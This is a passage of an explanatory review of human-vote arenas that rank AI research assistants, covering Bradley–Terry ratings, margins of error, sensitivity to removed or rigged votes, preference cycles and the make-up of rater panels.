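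Chen and colleagues did not let any system search, because they wanted to compare the ability to generate ideas separately from the ability to find papers. They tested 14 language models and five agent frameworks, which are software that takes a language model through a series of steps, such as drafting several ideas, criticising them and choosing one. Each framework ran on two base models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, making 24 entrants in all.

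GPT-5.1 came first for overall quality with a rating of 1294. The AI-Researcher framework, running on DeepSeek V3.2, was second with 1277, ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both on 1221. DeepSeek V3.2 on its own came seventh with 1099.5. Because the base models also competed alone, readers can use this platform to directly compare the same model with and without a framework.

| Framework | On DeepSeek V3.2 | On GPT-4o | Tokens per proposal (DeepSeek) |
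|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1099.5 | 829.9 | 14,900 |
| AI-Researcher | 1276.5 | 971.8 | 99,100 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930.0 | 843.2 | 48,500 |
| ResearchAgent | 910.6 | 838.9 | 119,000 |
| SciMON | 871.7 | 728.1 | 32,600 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 820.9 | 675.2 | 104,500 |

AI-Researcher raised DeepSeek V3.2's rating by 177 points, which means that raters should prefer its proposals to the bare model's about 73% of the time, but it used nearly seven times the tokens. It also raised GPT-4o's rating by 142 points, so the benefit doesn't depend on one base model. The other four frameworks lowered DeepSeek V3.2's rating. On GPT-4o, two of them added about ten points and two subtracted a hundred or more. ResearchAgent used the most tokens of any entrant but finished 17th on DeepSeek V3.2.

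Chen and colleagues had to remove every part that fetched outside information, so it would be unfair to conclude that those four frameworks don't work. SciMON lost its search for related papers and concepts, ResearchAgent lost its literature search, and MOOSE-Chem lost the chemistry collection it was built around and had to write about computer science. AI-Researcher also lost its search tools, along with the parts that write code and run experiments. But it kept the steps that propose several directions, choose among them and write up the choice in a fixed structure, which suit this task well. Chen and colleagues credit the gain to better use of the base model's reasoning, but the same votes could also result from a fuller write-up of an equally good idea.

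Another risk of starting from published papers is that a model may have been trained on the hidden paper and reproduce its idea. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how closely a system's proposals resembled the hidden papers and how highly the system was rated. This is somewhat reassuring, but on their similarity measure, proposals scored nearly the same on average against the hidden paper (0.935) as against another system's proposal on the same topic (0.933).

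They also ran a second fit that treated "both bad" votes as more than ties. They added an imaginary proposal of acceptable quality and counted each "both bad" vote as a loss to it for both entrants. The order of the systems hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.999 between the two fits for overall quality. This is partly because "both bad" votes were rare, making up 0.4% of comparisons for the average system in the top six and 4.5% for the average system in the bottom six.

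### Deep Research Comparator: votes on the steps as well as the report

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, describes a platform that shows raters each agent's intermediate steps next to its final report. Raters choose the better report, and can also approve or disapprove of individual steps and highlight good or bad passages.

The first trial had three agents, 176 questions and 17 raters, who were university students and industry researchers. The questions came from general web research. Four fixed ones, which several raters judged, covered subjects such as golf property in Spain and the remote car starter industry. Raters had to pick a winner, because the trial version had no button for a tie or for "both bad".

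GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, came first with 1135. Perplexity's Deep Research scored 1087, and Simple DeepResearch, a basic agent the team built as a reference point, had a fixed score of 1000. The basic agent searched a stored collection of web pages from 2022, which may partly explain its low score.

The 1,281 votes on steps gave a different order. Raters approved of 75% of GPT Researcher's steps, compared with 91% for Perplexity and 90% for the basic agent. *Deep Research Comparator* suggests that the gap comes from what the agents display. GPT Researcher runs several agents at once and displays brief, loosely ordered messages, while the basic agent displays its reasoning in full. This explanation is simpler than the possibility that a good report can come from a poor process. Developers choose what their agents display, so votes on steps partly measure how clearly an agent's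 work is displayed.

### The designs side by side

| | SciArena | LitReview Arena | Ideation Arena | Deep Research Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about the literature | Review an AI topic | Propose a new method in computer science | Write a report from web research |
| Raters | 102 recruited researchers, then the public | 105 researchers matched to topics | 105 computer scientists matched to topics | 17 students and industry researchers |
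| Source of questions | The raters | Highly cited surveys | Reference lists of published papers | The raters, plus four fixed questions |
| What both systems are given | The question and the same 30 passages | The topic only | The same titles and abstracts, with no search | The question only |
| Human baseline | None | Human drafts | None | None |
| Size | 20,832 votes | About 3,000 judgments, five verdicts each | Over 6,000 judgments, five verdicts each | 176 questions |
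| First place | o3 | Human drafts, then GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | GPT Researcher |

Giving both systems the same sources makes a result easier to explain, because differences in searching can't affect the votes. It also makes the test less like ordinary use, where a product's search tools come with its model. A researcher choosing a product would learn more from a comparison of complete systems, even if they couldn't tell from the votes whether the search tools or the model made the difference.

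Only LitReview Arena can show how the systems compare with people. Ideation Arena could also have included human entries, since each reading list came from a paper in which researchers had made their own proposal, but Chen and colleagues used those papers only for the similarity check. GPT-5.1 ranked first there, which means that raters preferred its proposals to those of 23 other AI entrants, but its proposals might still be worse than a competent doctoral student's.

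LitReview Arena and Ideation Arena are also not fully independent. Their papers share eight authors, and each reports 105 raters from similar fields, so many of the same people may have voted on both. If the two platforms' results agree on what researchers value, that may partly reflect the preferences of a single group of raters.

SciArena and Ideation Arena, which come from separate teams, share several models but rank some of them differently. On SciArena, o3 is 72 points above GPT-5.1, so raters should prefer its answers about 60% of the time. On Ideation Arena, o3 is 210 points below GPT-5.1, so raters should prefer GPT-5.1's proposals about 77% of the time. The difference in tasks could explain this, since a model can be good at summarising thirty passages and less good at inventing a method. But the raters and model settings also differed, and GPT-5.1's SciArena rating is based on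 only 200 votes, so chance may have contributed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also ranks lower on Ideation Arena (tenth of 24) than on SciArena (fourth of 38).

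## How certain a rating is

GPT-5.1's rating on SciArena is based on 200 votes. If other researchers had asked other questions, the votes and the rating would have been somewhat different. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and its size depends mainly on the number of votes.

Suppose two systems are exactly equal, so that each vote is a coin toss. After n votes, one system's share will typically miss 50% by about 0.5/√n, which is called the standard error. For 100 votes that is 5 percentage points. In 95% of such samples the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, here between about 40% and 60%. Near an even split, one percentage point of the vote is worth about 7 rating points, so the 95% margin on the gap between the two systems is

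margin ≈ 1.96 × 173.7 × 2/√n ≈ 681/√n

This gives about ±68 points for 100 votes, ±22 for 1,000 and ±7 for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

### The bootstrap

On a real leaderboard the systems aren't equal and each has met many opponents, so platforms usually find the margin by simulation. The method, called the bootstrap, treats the votes on file as a stand-in for all the votes that researchers might have cast:

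1. From a file of n votes, draw n votes at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some votes turn up two or three times, and about 37% don't turn up at all.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to this resample and write down every system's rating.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Sort each system's ratings and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is its 95% bootstrap interval.

Zhao and colleagues use 100 bootstrap resamples for SciArena, which is few for a 95% interval because each end depends on the two or three most extreme resamples. A thousand would make the ends more stable and require only more computing time. Zhao and colleagues also enter every vote twice to handle ties, so the resampling has to come before the doubling. Otherwise 100 votes count as 200, and a margin of error of 68 points shrinks to 48.

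Small samples give very wide margins of error. In the earlier example with three systems and thirty votes, A led B by 131 points. By the usual formula, the margin of error on that lead is about ±195 points, so the votes don't establish that A is better than B.

### SciArena's leaders

At SciArena's threshold of 100 votes, a model's 95% range is about 136 points wide, while the January 2026 leaderboard spans 322 points. The model with the fewest votes, Olmo 3.1 32B, had 128 votes and a rating of 964. The ratings of 17 other models fall within its margin of about ±60 points.

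Zhao and colleagues plot bootstrap intervals in their appendix. The margins below are approximations from the vote counts, using the formula above.

| Model | Votes | Rating | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1,076 | 1151 | 1131–1172 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 341 | 1126 | 1090–1163 |
| GPT-5 | 357 | 1122 | 1086–1159 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 215 | 1086 | 1040–1133 |
| GPT-5.1 | 200 | 1080 | 1032–1128 |

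The margin on the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The gap between o3 and Claude 4.1 Opus is 25 ± 42 points. Two equal models with these vote counts would end up at least 25 points apart about one time in four, so the votes don't show which model is better. The same is true of o3 and GPT-5. The votes do put o3 ahead of GPT-5.1, by 72 ± 52 points.

The separate ratings for each field are much less certain. GPT-5.1 scored 1161 in natural science and 996 in the humanities and social sciences, but this gap may not reflect a large difference in ability. If its 200 votes were spread evenly over the four fields, each of those ratings has a margin of error of nearly 100 points. These are also the highest and lowest of its four scores, so a wide gap between them is more likely to arise by chance.

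### Ranks that allow for uncertainty

To account for uncertainty, Chatbot Arena let models share a rank. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. LMArena grew out of Chatbot Arena, and an old snapshot of its *Leaderboard Overview* shows Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451 and a version of Claude Opus 4.1 at 1446, both ranked first. Gemini's roughly 54,000 votes and Claude's 21,000 were too few to separate them.

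This rule puts the first four models in the table above joint first and GPT-5.1 second. The rule is cautious. The ranges for o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview overlap by two points, but the difference between their ratings is 65 ± 51, which is evidence that o3 is better. Two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear, because both ratings are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions at once. A better method is to record each model's rank in every bootstrap resample and publish the range that covers 95% of those ranks, such as "first to third".

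When several models are nearly equal, luck in the votes probably also helps decide which one ranks first, and that model's rating is then somewhat too high. A developer who privately tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from the same effect.

### Votes that are not independent

All these margins assume that votes are independent. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, point out that platform votes often aren't, since the same person, or similar people, may vote on several questions. If one of SciArena's 102 recruited researchers likes long answers, that preference affects about 130 votes. A hundred more votes from the same person would add little evidence about what other researchers prefer.

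Survey statisticians measure the information lost when one rater's votes are correlated with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per rater on the system in question and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. Even a weak correlation matters when each rater votes many times. If each researcher cast about ten votes on o3 and ρ were, for illustration, 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 1,076 votes on o3 would then carry as much information as about 570 independent ones, and its margin would grow from ±21 to ±29.

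Questions can cause the same problem. If five raters judge the same two answers and one answer contains a bad mistake, all five votes may go the same way.

The remedy is to resample whole groups of votes. To resample by rater, one draws 102 names with replacement from the 102 raters, takes all the votes of each person drawn, counting them again each time the name is repeated, and refits the model. The resulting interval allows for the chance that a different panel would have had different tastes. Resampling by question works the same way and allows for a different set of questions. A platform with repeated raters and repeated questions can run both and publish the wider interval. Either method needs a reasonable number of groups. *Deep Research Comparator* had only 17 raters, so two or three people could greatly change the ratings in a resample, and the interval would be unreliable.

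### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require votes to be independent. They look for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

One way to test a ranking is to see whether removing a few votes changes the order of two systems. Trying every set of votes is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. Instead, the method uses the fitted rating model to estimate how much the gap between two systems would change without each vote. Surprising votes, such as a strong system's loss to a weak one, matter most. The votes with the most influence on the gap are removed, and the model is fitted again to see whether the order has changed. The search starts with the pairs of systems that have the closest ratings and takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

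The refit means every reversal they report is real. But the search can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would cause the same reversal, for example when several votes matter a lot together but little individually. So removing the reported number of votes is enough to cause a reversal, but removing fewer might be too.

On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for programming projects to put on a CV. When asked to compare the answers, GPT-5.1 favored GPT-4's both times. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. When Huang and colleagues used the shared ranks described above, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models tied for first.

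The rankings are less fragile than this suggests. Two removals are enough mainly because the two GPT-4 versions were almost level, which an interval would also show. After Huang and colleagues took out every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals. They also ran 100 trials in which they removed 1% of the votes at random. The leader stayed the same in 77 of the trials on Chatbot Arena and in all of them on every other dataset. By a rough calculation, removing about fifteen of Claude 4.1 Opus's most surprising losses on SciArena would bring it level with o3.

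The most robust ranking in Huang and colleagues' datasets came from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with votes from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. It took 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.7%) to move the top place from GPT-4 to Claude v1. They suggest that the ranking was more robust because the raters were experts and the questions were carefully written.

The evidence that expert raters make a ranking sturdier is weak. When a language model judged MT-bench instead, the ranking was still fairly sturdy, since changing the leader meant removing 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7%). Most of the contrast with Chatbot Arena must therefore come from something other than expert raters. MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top two weren't successive versions of the same product. On average, a third of all votes involve the leader when there are six models, but only about 3%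 do with Chatbot Arena's 64, so the same number of influential votes is a much smaller share of the total there. A fair test would have experts and a crowd judge the same answers from the same models.

### Reversing and adding votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extend the method from removing votes to reversing them, adding new ones and removing whole models. The table shows how many changes each team found to be enough to replace the leader. It includes two sports datasets that both teams used for comparison.

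| Dataset | Judges | Votes | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Crowd | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena | Crowd | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Vision Arena | Crowd | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
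| NBA basketball | Game results | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The two teams' removal counts differ on several datasets, possibly because the teams search or treat ties differently. The count of 179 removals for WebDev Arena looks like a failure of the search. A reversal takes a win from one side and gives it to the other, so it should have about the same effect as two removals, as it does in most of the other rows. The 12 reversals for WebDev Arena should therefore correspond to about 24 removals.

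Changing the leader by adding votes takes more effort. On Chatbot Arena, nine extra votes were enough, even when the favorite won each of them. Someone who controls only which models are compared could therefore decide a close race without falsifying any votes. On MT-bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, none of the additions tried, up to 5% of the data, changed the leader.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counts a change of order only if the two intervals no longer overlap. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes to the data on average. At the boundary they tested on Chatbot Arena, between 22nd and 23rd place, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19. Publishing intervals therefore makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate, but 19 votes are still very few.

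To study deliberate manipulation, they simulated an attacker who sees a stream of comparisons and votes to push a chosen model past a rank boundary. Their method needed about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for an earlier vote-rigging method. A platform can use the same calculations to reduce uncertainty by choosing which models to compare next. On Chatbot Arena, 25 well-chosen votes cut their measure of total uncertainty by only about 1%, while randomly chosen votes slightly increased it.

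Removing one model had larger effects. Deleting the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with the 6% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this, because resampling votes almost never removes a whole model.

### A score with little behind it

Studies with expert raters often have far fewer votes. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can solve AI research problems without looking anything up. Twenty AI researchers each compared eight pairs of proposed solutions, spending three to four minutes on each pair.

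One comparison was between two versions of the system that both used GPT-OSS-120B to write drafts but used different models as the outside critic. Of the raters who chose a winner on originality, 67.9% preferred the version in which GPT-OSS-120B was also the critic. That would be a lead of about 130 Elo points, larger than the gap between first and fifth place on SciArena. But the percentages work out at only 19 wins to 9, with 24 ties, so the lead has a margin of error of about ±138 points. Mishra and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.09). Counting ties as half wins reduces the lead to 68 points, with a margin of error of ±69.

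The experts' votes were also not independent. Half of the 160 comparisons concerned 20 shared problems, each judged by four experts, but the significance tests treat every vote as independent. If this overlap doubled the variance (a design effect of 2), the finding that experts thought the AI solutions solved the problem better than the published ones (73.5% of decided votes) would remain significant. The finding that the AI solutions were more original (65.2%) would be borderline.

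With 16 to 20 votes per system, the margin of error for two equal systems is 150 to 170 points, and the bootstrap starts to become unreliable. A system that won 14 of its 16 votes would win all 16 in about 12% of resamples, and a resample with no losses gives no finite rating. With so few votes, the count of wins and losses is more informative than a rating.

### What a 25-point difference costs

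With about 740 direct votes between two systems, the margin of error on the gap between their ratings is 25 points. If the true gap is also 25 points, a study of this size has only an even chance of detecting it, because the measured gap will fall below 25 points half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,500 votes.

These figures apply only if every vote is between the two systems. On a leaderboard where most votes involve other opponents, each of the two would need about 3,000 votes. The highest count for any model on SciArena was 2,112.

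Comparing long reports takes many hours, mostly because experts have to read them. Suppose an expert takes 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on the same question, two of them from the systems of interest. Each session then gives one direct vote between those two systems, and 1,500 sessions take 1,125 to 1,250 hours. For a panel of 102 researchers, like SciArena's, that is 11 or 12 hours each to determine which of the two systems is rated higher. The third report adds some indirect evidence, which could reduce the number of sessions by at most a third. A design effect of 2 would double the number of sessions. Larger gaps take much less time to detect. A 100-point lead takes only about 100 sessions, or 75 to 83 hours.

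## The assumption that each system has one fixed strength

Margins of error allow for luck in the votes, but they take for granted that the Bradley–Terry model describes how raters choose. The model makes four assumptions:

1. A single number, β, captures everything about a system that affects its chance of winning.
2. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference β_A − β_B.
3. A system's β stays the same for as long as the platform collects votes.
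4. The odds between A and B don't depend on which other systems are present.

Fang and colleagues explain that models of this kind imply strong stochastic transitivity. If raters prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, the rate at which they prefer A to C must be at least as high as either of those rates. SciArena's 38 ranked systems form 703 pairs, each of which could have its own win rate, but the model describes them all with 37 independent numbers.

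### A cycle that the ratings hide

Suppose A beats B in 8 votes out of 10, B beats C in 8 out of 10, and C beats A in 8 out of 10. Each system wins 10 of its 20 votes, so all three get a rating of 1000 and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A researcher choosing between A and B would see no difference in their ratings, even though voters preferred A 80% of the time. Collecting ten thousand votes on each pair, in the same proportions, would narrow the margins of error but leave all three ratings at 1000.

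The ratings also start to depend on which other systems are included. Suppose B's developer adds a near-copy of B, which wins half its votes against B and does as well as B against the others. A now has two opponents it usually beats, and C has two it usually loses to. The new ratings are 1053 for A, 1000 for both versions of B, and 947 for C. They imply that A beats C 65% of the time, although C still wins 8 of the 10 votes between them.

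### How research assistants could form a cycle

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, explains that systematic cycles can arise when objects have several aspects of interest and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. Answers to literature questions fit that description. Suppose three assistants rank as follows on three qualities:

| Assistant | Coverage | Brevity | Citations |
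|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Concise | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Well cited | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A rater might compare two answers on coverage, citations and brevity, and pick the one that is better on at least two of the three. That rater would prefer the thorough answer to the concise one for its coverage and citations, the concise answer to the well-cited one for its coverage and brevity, and the well-cited answer to the thorough one for its brevity and citations. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle.

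Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, require systems that are close in overall quality and good at different things. In LitReview Arena, a system that did well on one quality usually did well on the rest, so cycles were unlikely. Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking on overall utility correlated at 0.99 with the ranking on structure, 0.96 with research suggestions and 0.90 with coverage.

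### How often cycles occur

The available measurements come from general chat and question answering. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had language models compare answers to a varied set of instructions. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, its preferences among three systems contradicted each other on 4% of instructions if the systems were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% if all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself on 21–23% of instructions in every case. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a contradiction 25% of the time, so most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's contradictions probably occurred because it couldn't tell the answers apart.

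The type of question may matter less than the judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports contradictions in 4.7% of cases with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5.

A rating averages over many questions, so a cycle on one question has little effect on it. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 systems. The sizes of the gaps between systems were still inconsistent, so ranking the systems by win rate against one fixed opponent gave different orders for different opponents. Comparing every pair of systems and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.950 to 0.964.

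Early human votes from Chatbot Arena also show a clear order at the top. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gave each of 20 models a Copeland score, which is the number of opponents a model beats in a majority of their head-to-head votes. The top five scored 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15, which is possible only if each of them beat every model ranked below it. But *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that Arena votes violated the stronger transitivity conditions, even though GPT-4 beat every other model studied. Some of these violations could be due to chance, since win rates are noisy for pairs with few votes.

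### Votes between related models

The largest test used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared the direct result for each pair of models with the result implied by their votes against shared opponents. For models from different developers, the two results agreed almost perfectly on average.

Votes between related models were more lopsided than the ratings implied. In log-odds, the factor was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Two related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them may depend on the few details where they differ. The effect was larger for pairs with more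 similar wording and formatting, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard. Ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues also tried more flexible statistical models that can represent cycles. These improved predictions by at most 0.02% overall and did worse on pairs not used to fit them. On this evidence, one strength per system is a good approximation for a large, general leaderboard. The result may not fully apply to a specialist platform, where fewer raters and a narrower task mean less averaging to smooth out cycles.

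The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the new version's win rate against the old one to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents remained 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were used.

Votes on pairs of answers can't show whether a third option changes the odds between the two. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic objection to assuming that it doesn't in 1960, and his point is now usually explained with buses. If a traveller is choosing between a car and a red bus, adding an identical blue bus should mostly take trips from the red bus, not from the car. Bakshi and colleagues tested the assumption by showing four machine judges answers from two systems, A and B, along with a third answer. Replacing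 an unrelated third answer with one from a near-copy of A raised the odds of B over A by about 10%. When they compared choices within the same question, the effect fell to about 3% and could have been zero. This is relevant to studies in which experts rank three reports together, especially if two of the reports come from versions of one product.

### Strength that changes over time

Chen and colleagues found steady results between unchanged models in 2024, which suggests that a fixed version of a model keeps roughly the same strength. But many research assistants are not fixed versions. A deep-research product combines a language model with a search engine, an index of papers and a set of instructions, and its developer can change any of these without changing the product's name. If a product improves from 1000 to 1100 halfway through a study, the pooled votes will give a rating near 1050,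 which is accurate for neither version. The margin of error still shrinks as votes accumulate, so the rating appears more certain even when it is out of date.

Fang and colleagues describe models in which strength varies over time, but these require enough votes in each period. Dividing o3's 1,076 SciArena votes into six equal periods would leave about 180 in each and widen the margin of error on its rating from ±21 points to about ±51. If a developer offers dated versions, rating each one separately is simpler.

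### Checking LitReview Arena's ratings

In LitReview Arena, the AI systems won 208 (23.0%) of the 904 decisive matches against human drafts on overall utility. On the usual scale, the ratings imply only about 43 wins, assuming all nine systems met the human drafts equally often.

The remaining explanations for this mismatch are a different scale or a different set of votes, since neither cycles nor the treatment of ties explains it. Even with cycles, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would match the human drafts' total wins. Counting ties as half wins would raise the AI systems' share above 23%.

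Zhao and colleagues say in their appendix that they fitted a Bradley–Terry model and also computed Elo ratings, starting at 1500 with K = 32. They don't say how they converted the Bradley–Terry strengths into points. The ratings in the main table average 1000, so they can't be the Elo ratings, which would still average 1500 after updates. The ratings from a small biology pilot in the same appendix do average 1500, which suggests that the tables don't all use the same method.

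The simplest explanation is that the published rating gaps are too large. If matches were evenly spread, a win rate of 23% would require gaps about 30% as large. One possible error, multiplying β by 400 instead of by 400/ln 10, would explain much of the difference because it makes every gap 2.3 times too large. GPT-5.2's real chance against a human draft would then be about 37% instead of 22%, and the overall win rate could reach 23% if the human drafts mostly met the stronger systems.

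The ratings and the 904 matches may also be based on different kinds of votes. Several experts judged some pairs of drafts, and Zhao and colleagues used majority verdicts to reduce the influence of individual taste. If the ratings came from majority verdicts and the 904 matches are individual votes, the ratings would exaggerate the gaps between systems. For example, if three independent raters each have a 23% chance of preferring the AI draft, it wins the majority only 13% of the time.

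The appendix also gives ratings for Open Deep Research and SurveyForge, and their rating gaps from human drafts imply win rates of 39% and 35%. It doesn't specify whether their matches are among the 904. Those matches would have to make up more than half of the 904 to bring the overall win rate to 23%, which is unlikely for an additional test on a subset of topics. None of these explanations is certain, but Zhao and colleagues have released their data, so refitting the ratings on a stated scale could settle the question.

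### What a rating means when the model is wrong

Chiang and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry score without claiming that the model is true. They define the score as the β values that would best predict the votes if the platform collected an unlimited number, spread equally across all pairs. These values exist whether or not raters follow the model. Because every pair has the same number of votes, the values rank systems by their average win rate against the rest of the pool, which is a reasonable thing for a leaderboard to report.

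The usual formula for the error in a score assumes that the votes vary as the model predicts. Chiang and colleagues instead use "sandwich" standard errors, which are calculated from how far the actual votes fall from the predictions. With enough independent votes, these give valid confidence intervals for the best-fit score even if the model is wrong.

This reply justifies the leaderboard as an average, but not the predictions for individual pairs. In the cycle, all three systems correctly get a best-fit score of 1000, and a narrow interval around that score is also correct, yet the prediction for every pair is off by 30 percentage points. The best-fit score also changes when a near-copy of one of the systems is added to the pool.

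### Alternatives and their costs

The most direct alternative is to publish the full win matrix, the observed win rate for every pair. This requires no assumption about strengths, but it leaves few votes for each pair. If all 20,832 SciArena votes had been spread evenly over its 703 ranked pairs, each pair would have had about 30 votes and a margin of error of ±18 percentage points. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) reduces the number of votes needed by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the matrix. For most platforms, an easier step would be to publish the direct results for pairs of leading systems next to the ratings, so that readers can see where they differ.

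Another option is to give each system several strengths. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) splits the log-odds between systems into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. It then extends Elo to cover some of the cyclic part. In the simplest version, each system has a rating r and two further numbers, u and v:

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + (u_A v_B − v_A u_B)

If A, B and C have equal ratings and their (u, v) points are evenly spaced around a circle of the right size, the formula reproduces the 80% cycle exactly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to models that learn human preferences. The formula needs three numbers per system instead of one, and no single ranking accounts for all its predictions. The Arena results suggest that the extra numbers often fit noise.

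Social-choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, offers rules that don't assume strengths. One is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins by 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five voters prefer blue to everything else. Switching to Borda would change little, because Bradley–Terry gives the same order when every pair has equally many votes. Borda is easier to explain, but it is unfair to systems that have faced harder opponents.

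A maximal lottery gives each system a probability instead of a score. A system drawn at random using these probabilities wins, on average, at least half the votes against any rival. In the three-way cycle, each system gets a probability of one third. If a near-copy of B joins, the two versions share B's third, and A and C keep theirs.

If one system beats all the others, it gets all the probability in the lottery, so the result doesn't show which system is second. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this happened with LMArena's pooled votes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the probability. They also show that the lottery can change sharply with the mix of voters. In their example, English speakers prefer system 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, each by 80% to 20%, while Spanish speakers have the same 80% cycle as above. With 51% English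 speakers, system 1 gets all the probability. With 49%, systems 1 and 3 get about half each, though Bradley–Terry ratings would move by only about three points. Khalaf and colleagues propose a version that protects the worst-served group, which requires someone to decide which groups count.

Even a perfect win matrix doesn't record who cast which votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that produce identical results for every pair of six models, although 40% of users in the first like the top three models least and every user in the second has a favourite among the top three. The paper proposes a ranking in which no large group would prefer some lower-placed model to everything at the top. This requires votes that can be linked to the same person, and the number needed per person grows roughly in proportion to the length of the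 top list that the guarantee covers. SciArena's recruited researchers cast about 130 votes each, which might be enough, but its public visitors cast only about two each. The mathematical guarantee is also too loose to be informative about a top ten, although the method did much better than its guarantee in tests based on LMArena data.

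## Who the raters are, and how far they agree

SciArena, LitReview Arena and Ideation Arena all collect votes from researchers, but researchers can differ greatly in how familiar they are with the question they judge. Some work in another area, some work in the same field or on the same problem, and some wrote the question themselves.

### What "expert" means on each platform

SciArena's 102 recruited raters wrote their own questions. Zhao and colleagues list 67 doctoral students and 35 other graduate students, with no postdoctoral researchers or professors. Physics, mathematics and history had only two raters each, while computer science had fifteen. The person who asks a question is the best judge of whether an answer meets their need, but they may judge its accuracy poorly because people often ask about things they don't know.

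On Ideation Arena and LitReview Arena, the topics come from published papers, and raters judge topics in fields they say are their own. On average, each of Ideation Arena's 105 raters claimed expertise in nearly five of eight areas of computer science, and 89 claimed natural language processing. The raters also named papers to Chen and colleagues, which helps match them to topics, but someone who lists five areas probably doesn't follow all of them closely.

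Knowing a field helps a rater notice what an answer leaves out. Zhao and colleagues describe a LitReview Arena comparison of two AI drafts on the brain's dopamine reward system. The rater thought Claude Opus 4.5's draft had the better structure, but marked it down on coverage because it never explained that scientists have no unified account of how the system works. A reader from another field would probably have missed that omission. Grok 4's draft won overall.

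Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used raters even closer to the problems. They asked scientists to judge AI ideas about the puzzles behind their own recent papers. Few people could know those problems better, but the scientists also had a stake in them because they had already published an answer.

We know least about SciArena's public visitors. Three of the platform's authors reviewed 150 of these visitors' votes but could not judge 17 because the topics were unfamiliar. They called 98 of the other 133 votes (74%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17%) debatable and 12 (9%) wrong. The reviewers could see each original vote. Voting without seeing it would have been a stronger test, because it is easier to find reasons for a verdict than to reach the same one independently.

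### How to measure agreement

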